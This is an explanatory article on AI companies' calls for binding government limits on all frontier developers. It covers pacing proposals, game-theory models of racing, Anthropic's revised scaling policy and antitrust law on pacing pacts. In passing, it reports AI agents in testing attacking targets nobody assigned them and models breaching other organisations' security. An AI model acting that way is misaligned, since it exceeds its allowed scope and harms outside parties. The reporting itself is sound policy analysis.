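# AI developers asking governments to impose binding limits on all competitors

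## What are AI developers asking governments to do?

Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have asked governments to regulate them and their competitors in the same way. Some of the proposed rules would require a company to do little more than publish its safety plans, while others would let officials stop it from building its next system.

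One of the most demanding proposals came on 30 November 2026 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot.) In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sketched a US law with five parts. First, a company near the front of the field would have to assess the risks of a new top model whenever it started training the model or using it in-house, and report serious incidents. Second, government agencies or government-licensed private testers would test the model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Third, outside assessors would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, much as supervisors do in banks. Fourth, after training a much more capable model, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build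 the next one, except for safety work. Fifth, officials could forbid the company to train or deploy a model past a given level of capability until safety and security had caught up.

The outline gives no figures for those levels. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would leave them to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models.

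### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both want new duties to apply only to these companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), would exempt startups, small developers and researchers who work nowhere near the frontier.

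A *voluntary commitment* is a safety promise that a company makes and may change without breaking a law. Anthropic announced one alongside its November proposal. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic could also shorten or drop it. A *binding limit* is a legal duty or prohibition with a penalty. The wait of 60 to 90 days would become one if Congress enacted it with a penalty for violations.

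*Licensing* is a rule under which a company needs official permission before it trains or releases certain models. If the regulator doesn't respond, the company must wait, whereas it could go ahead if the regulator only had a power to block. Amodei's November outline also uses the word in another sense. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wants testing by agencies or by outside organisations "they license", so there the outside tester needs the licence.

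To settle which companies a law covers, legislators often use a *compute threshold*, a legal cut-off set by the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. California's SB 53, a transparency law of 2025, draws its line at 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates the total like this:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters would cross California's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Most of the threshold's appeal is that a company can do this calculation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. However, the result is only a proxy for danger.

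Amodei's June 2026 proposal applied above a threshold of computing power, according to a summary by ypyl (2026), *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*. The threshold determines who must obey the law. In November he rejected a cap on computing power, which would limit how big a model anyone may train, and said he preferred limits tied to what a model can do.

*Pre-emption* means a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. It restrains no developer by itself, and it can remove existing restraints. Congress can write a national law as a floor, which states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which they may not. Amodei's November essay, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks for a floor in most areas. But Anthropic has lobbied at least once for a bill that would override certain state AI laws. Charlie Bullock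 of the policy organisation LawAI noted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that this bill, an industry draft of October 2026, was the only federal one the company's lobbyists had promoted.

### From publishing a plan to setting a speed

The mildest request is for a legal duty to publish safety information. In June 2025 Amodei asked for a national transparency standard. Leading companies were then publishing safety policies, but he pointed out that no federal statute required them to, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Complying with such a duty takes some staff time and may embarrass a company. Its value depends on how candid companies are, and thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He has the same worry about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

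Requests for incident reporting are more specific. Lehane wants developers to promptly notify victims in writing when a model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and does material damage or reads confidential data.

In an independent audit, an outsider makes the assessment instead of the company. OpenAI has backed audits in a Massachusetts bill, and it has backed a California bill on the registration and independence of AI auditors. Amodei's resident assessors, usually called *embedded evaluators*, would do similar work continuously, whereas auditors visit at intervals. Neither arrangement alone gives the outsider authority to halt a project.

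Proposals for mandatory testing before release are sometimes less strict than they look. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would require a CAISI evaluation before a model goes on sale. But the Institute for Security and Technology found that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. An understaffed CAISI therefore could not hold up a release past that deadline.

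In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for government power to block a release, which would close that gap. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the request as a step beyond the Trump administration's executive order on AI. Amodei argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical testing, and he described the change as a move from transparency to "binding regulation".

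However, developers have usually been using a model for some time before they release it to customers. Amodei's November outline would therefore let officials block internal training as well, according to Parekh's (2026) summary of the five principles in *AI*. This restricts a company far more, since it can stop a system from being created at all. It also makes the regulator's job harder. In criticism reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably tell how dangerous a given model will become, and that case-by-case approval could end up giving official approval to dangerous work.

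Limits on the pace of progress itself are furthest along the scale. The clearest example is the proposed 60-to-90-day wait, which would apply after every large advance, even if nobody had found a fault in the model. It targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. A second design, checkpoints, is a version of the *pacing* that Amodei (2026) called for in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Under the checkpoint design, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its developer could develop it further or deploy it.

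Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. By contrast, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

Some requests fall outside this scale because they would mainly bind parties other than the developers making them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The obligations would fall mainly on exporters such as Nvidia and on their Chinese customers.

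### Binding everyone and slowing everyone

Every domestic rule described so far could apply to all frontier developers in the United States, but most of these rules would not slow any of them down. If Congress required developers to publish safety plans, the five or so companies would each publish one and could still begin training their next models on the dates they had already chosen. A duty to report incidents need not delay training either. Audits take staff time but need not change the schedule unless the law requires the audit to end before the next stage begins.

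Developers often defend a call for regulation by saying that no company can safely slow down alone. A disclosure law does not solve that problem, because it does not require any company to slow down. It may be a good law for other reasons, and a published report may lead to public pressure or a lawsuit that makes a company more careful.

In September 2026, an appeal on the New York State Assembly's website called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). It added that such a deal should not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies. To slow development as such a deal would, a law would have to cover every developer that matters and delay the creation of more capable models, not just their sale to the public.

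Blocking a model's release differs in practice from blocking its training, because a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believed help from AI was much of the reason. If a company's newest model speeds up work on the next one, a rule that blocks only its release may reduce the company's revenue without slowing frontier AI development.

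Only the strong requests, for power to block training and internal use and for limits on pace, could substitute for an agreement. Even these come in weak versions. According to Bullock, the October draft would have let the government block only models that posed imminent catastrophic harm. A regulator with such a narrow power might never use it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a scathing response to the essay, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Over those six generations, Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days, and the proposed legal wait would add up to between 360 and 540 days. Both totals are upper bounds on the delay, because the rule covers only the newest model and researchers could keep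 working with the previous one. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, also quoted by Common Dreams, thinks that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's speed. He may be right, because a limit that binds every developer can still be too loose to prevent dangerously fast progress.

A developer can also support slowing down without asking for binding limits. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would slow down without waiting for Congress. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role, so it is hardly a request for law.

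### The main requests, May 2023 to November 2026

- **16 May 2023:** Altman asks a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models.
- **July 2023:** Amodei asks the same subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic tells California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047, a state safety bill, probably outweigh its costs; OpenAI opposes the bill and asks for federal rules instead.
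- **June 2025:** Amodei asks for a national transparency standard and opposes a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.
- **2025 to early 2026:** Anthropic supports transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.
- **10 June 2026:** Amodei asks for mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe releases.
- **By June 2026:** OpenAI proposes compulsory CAISI testing before release, without a power to block.
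- **9 September 2026:** OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability and endorses four California bills.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei asks democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic's lobbyists promote a draft federal bill that would pre-empt certain state laws.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei asks for power to block training and for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor.
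- **30 November 2026:** In the same essay Amodei backs three export-control bills, which OpenAI has also backed, while Congress negotiates over adding them to its year-end defence legislation.

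## Why would a company want the law to bind it too?

In his September essay, Amodei claimed that a coordinated slowdown would give frontier developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. A company that slows down alone can't count on keeping that advantage, because its rivals can use the delay to take its customers. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by carrying on. A company could therefore sincerely want a rule against racing and still race until the rule takes effect.

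### A game with two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one lab's payoff, which combines its profits with the harm it would suffer in a disaster. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows, the lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the lab gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by slowing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't fix it, since a lab that believes its rival will slow still gains by racing. An enforceable contract might fix it, but competition law restricts what rivals can agree to.

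Now add a law against racing, with an expected penalty E in the same units as the payoffs:

E = chance of detection × fine

Racing alone now yields 4 − E, and racing together yields 2 − E. If the rival slows, slowing is better only if 3 > 4 − E, so E must be above 1. If the rival races, slowing is better only if 0 > 2 − E, so E must be above 2.

If E is between 1 and 2, each lab wants to do whatever the other does. Take E = 1.5. Racing alone brings 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual slowing. But a lab that slows while its rival races gets 0, and it would get 0.5 by racing too. Two labs that distrust each other may therefore keep racing, in which case the law makes both poorer. If E is above 2, each lab does better by slowing whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. Both then slow, nobody pays a fine, and each gets the full 3, so a company can gain by asking for a severe penalty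 on itself.

The fines in existing AI laws are tiny on this scale. If one unit is $1 billion, E for a single violation of California's SB 53 is at most 0.001, even if detection is certain, because the law caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or 0.3. A company can also obey both laws and still race. The power to stop a training run, which Amodei requested in November, would be a stronger deterrent than these fines, since a lab that officials caught could lose the model.

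### Hockey helmets

The standard illustration of the problem comes from ice hockey. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a Newsweek report on players who went without helmets even after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't because the others didn't. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that viewers of a Boston television channel knew he did not.

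Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. The secrecy makes the vote useful evidence of what players want, because they can't use it to improve their reputations. AI companies make their requests in public, which may also help their reputations.

Schelling then extended the dilemma to any number of participants. His key quantity, k, is the smallest number who would be better off holding back together even if nobody else joined them. If k equals the whole group, only an agreement among everyone would benefit its members. If k is smaller, a partial coalition can gain, though those who stay out gain more. Sometimes the result depends on how many remain outside. Schelling noted that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers can benefit from restraining itself.

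### Models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

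Start with the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Balancing the gain against the loss gives

s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

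This model has no regulator, but its formula shows how one could help both teams. Each of the two hostile teams has a one-in-two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-two chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. A rule that forced both to take full precautions would raise that payoff to 0.5 without changing either team's chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety. This result is awkward for supporters of transparency laws. However, the teams in their model choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other does.

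*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, racing and mutual pacing are both stable, and the firms may end up in either. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps going. Fear of disaster has the same effect here as the penalty E in the two-lab game. In the intermediate range, a law could help by moving the firms from racing to mutual pacing.

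Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a system can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to regulation than the 2013 result, since real companies watch each other and respond.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares one company's restraint with a common rule. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When the labs race, the period from automated AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the common pace that maximises the labs'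 combined payoff, ignoring losses to everyone else, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If only one lab adopts this pace, the other two slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. Acting alone, the lab achieves about 27 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore estimates what restraint would achieve if labs were racing, and isn't evidence that they are. Under Gan's payoff formula, the common rule more than triples each lab's expected payoff if racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but raises it by only about a fifth if the chance is 25 percent. An executive who puts the chance below 25 percent has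 little commercial reason to ask for such a law.

Gan also tested a rule that doesn't limit speed. If every lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. If the labs devote the same share to safety and also keep to a common pace, the chance falls to 4 percent.

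Other models suggest that a badly designed minimum for safety spending may achieve little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes perfect enforcement and finds a gap between what firms spend on safety and what would be best for the industry. A minimum that firms already meet doesn't change their spending. If auditors force the provider of an underlying model to make it safer, the firms that build products on it need to do less safety work of their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also separates the maker of a general model from the specialists who adapt it, sets a minimum safety investment for each, and warns that weak rules can make matters worse.

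### Anthropic's promise to pause

There is less evidence about how people and companies actually behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. But these findings came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment didn't test a shared danger because the risk fell on the individual player. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also found limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

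The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) shows that this commitment always had an exception, which was at first limited to an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

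On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It kept its existing safeguards and turned more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic will now adopt the more demanding safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's new policy repeats the collective-action argument almost word for word. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for action by others, and that the US government had moved slowly. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some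 of the required protections alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put less weight on competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) said he wanted above all to correct design flaws. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered a costly pause with little public benefit, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements.

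Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people relied on the pledge and that breaking it makes later cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, though he thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considered unworkable. Williams and Freund objected that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for strong regulation. A few months later, Amodei asked for government power to block releases.

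The episode supports the claim that competition leads companies to weaken burdensome promises, but it isn't a clean test, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. A company that simply wanted to keep growing could have given the same explanation. Still, the part of the policy that spread was the less demanding one. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks, the kind of influence Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Publishing a framework demands much less than pausing, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic has also kept changing the policy, and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May.

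### When the argument fails

The argument fails, first, if the companies don't prefer mutual slowing. If the payoff from racing together in the two-lab game were 3.5 instead of 2, a law that made both labs slow would lower each lab's payoff by half a unit, and neither would have any reason to request it. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, both firms likewise earn more by racing together than by pacing together. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that much of the harm from AI may fall on third parties. The public could therefore need a law that every company opposes.

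Karnofsky said in February that today's situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But each side in a prisoner's dilemma also exploits the other's restraint, so his objection holds only if those companies would rather everyone raced than everyone slowed down. He didn't name the companies, and he acknowledged that the situation might change.

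By September, Amodei was calling for this kind of coordination. He said he was convinced because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a company that comes to believe the danger is greater can leave the range where it prefers to race.

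A law also fails if officials can't detect breaches. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the fine must exceed 20 units to push E above 2. That is five times what a lab gets by racing alone, and a company might be unable to pay it. Secrecy is especially tempting when everyone else obeys, because a small hidden advance is then enough to take the lead. Anthropic had trouble telling whether its own models had crossed a threshold, which suggests that an outside regulator would struggle too. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, which he considers the key step in verifying any commitment to pace development.

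Finally, the law may not cover an important competitor. Suppose two covered labs would each get a payoff of 2 by racing and 3 by both slowing down. If a third lab keeps racing and reduces their payoff from 3 to 1, they would be better off without the law. If the third lab is so far behind that their payoff falls only to 2.5, they still gain. A US law would bind the domestic frontier developers but not their Chinese competitors, so whether the US developers would benefit depends partly on how close those competitors are.

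## Could companies slow down together without a law?

AI companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) replied that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal. Under US competition law, an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be as illegal as an agreement to fix prices.

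### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They usually judge whether a restraint is unreasonable under the *rule of reason*, by weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are normally illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without considering any justification.

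A pact to train no model above a certain capability for six months looks a lot like a limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that hardly any safety argument could save a pact that a court treats as per se illegal. The labs could reply that courts reserve per se treatment for restraints they know well, and that nobody has litigated one like this. Even if they won that point, they would still have to defend the pact under the rule of reason.

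Safety is a weak defence there too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that decision, only benefits to competition count, so companies couldn't defend a pact on the grounds that it would save lives. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pact.

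In the two-lab game, this liability reduces the payoff from slowing together. If its expected cost is more than 1 unit, that payoff drops from 3 to less than the 2 each lab gets when both race, so even two labs that trust each other completely will race.

The legal risk also grows as the agreement becomes more effective. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause work on it and notify the others. The others would then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and a high risk if the labs sign a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which every lab contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.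 The labs need commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties to trust each other, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that they had an agreement.

Congress has already protected some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had reassured companies.

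Informal encouragement from officials wouldn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices up argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant immunity. Labs that agreed to a slowdown at a White House meeting might therefore still lose in court.

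The European Union has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Companies can escape the ban if they prove that their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI labs would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one, but their lawyers would still have to explain why the same rule shouldn't apply.

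### Why rivals may ask for the law together

Competitors have much more freedom when they ask a government to restrain them. Two Supreme Court cases established this protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit people from jointly seeking a law, even one that would restrain trade or create a monopoly. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials, even when the lobbyists want to eliminate competition.

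Frontier developers may therefore draft a bill together, lobby for it together and hope that it damages their rivals. If they sincerely want the bill to pass, a selfish motive doesn't cost them their protection. (This also means that the doctrine can't tell us whether a request serves the public.)

The protection doesn't cover a *sham*, in which a company uses a government process to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the result. It could be a sham, for example, if a lab filed baseless objections with a regulator every time a rival sought approval for a model, just to impose costs and delay. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham only if it is so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and the company is trying to hurt a competitor through the process itself. A campaign for a licensing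 law would be hard to call a sham, since the companies would want the law.

A second limit is more relevant to labs that want to slow down. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They were trying to influence a government, but the Supreme Court still found their boycott illegal per se, because the lawyers themselves had imposed the restraint on trade. By the same reasoning, labs could lawfully ask Congress for a pause but might break the law by agreeing to stop training until Congress acted.

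A law would remove most of the problem. Felstead notes that companies are plainly not conspiring when they obey a statute that requires them to stop at a given capability. He calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The September exchange

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he mentioned mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman, Elon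 Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei the same day.

By the next day, David Sacks had responded to the companies. Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still chaired the president's science and technology council, told them that they were the frontier and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval regime that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

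Altman also wrote, in a post after his initial endorsement, that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start, though he welcomed a federal framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. According to NDTV Profit, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a project is safe, before any reinforcement-learning run it expects to raise capability significantly. He wanted other companies to develop their own standards and thought international coordination would need government support.

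On 15 September OpenAI's Lehane disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and said these talks needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown. The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

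Three days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

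### Is Sacks right?

Sacks is right that a lab doesn't need permission to slow down. It can test a model for longer, cancel a training run or invite outside evaluators, and several labs have delayed models on their own. A company may also copy a rival's precautions. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Antitrust law is therefore no excuse for taking no precautions.

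Copying a rival's slowdown becomes riskier if a company has publicly invited its rivals to act together. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and demanded the same terms from each. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy. The September posts look like thin evidence of a deal, since Altman's endorsement set no speed, date or capability limit.

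 The plaintiffs' own lawyers obviously disagree, and private messages between the companies could change the picture.

Sacks's advice is also ambiguous. If he meant that the companies should agree with each other not to build superintelligence, section 1 may forbid such an agreement. If he meant that each should decide for itself, his advice is lawful but doesn't help a lab whose rival decides to go ahead.

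If Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, they couldn't compel a third developer to join them. If they jointly pressed chip suppliers or cloud companies to cut it off, they could face a second antitrust claim, for a boycott. The third developer would carry on, and the cautious labs would be little better placed than the lone lab in Gan's model, whose restraint achieved only a fraction of what a common rule would. An earlier call for a voluntary slowdown came in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

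Sacks could answer that liability will restrain the third developer, and it may deter a company from selling a model likely to injure its customers. But product liability mostly concerns products that reach the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Other parts of the law cover negligence, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses. Congress could require approval for new models and still leave liability in place.

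Sacks's case against a waiver is stronger, because a waiver would only let willing companies make a deal and wouldn't bind the third developer either. But the possibility that a rival will decline is a reason to want a law, and Sacks opposes the kind of law that would bind that rival.

### Exemptions and guidance by December 2026

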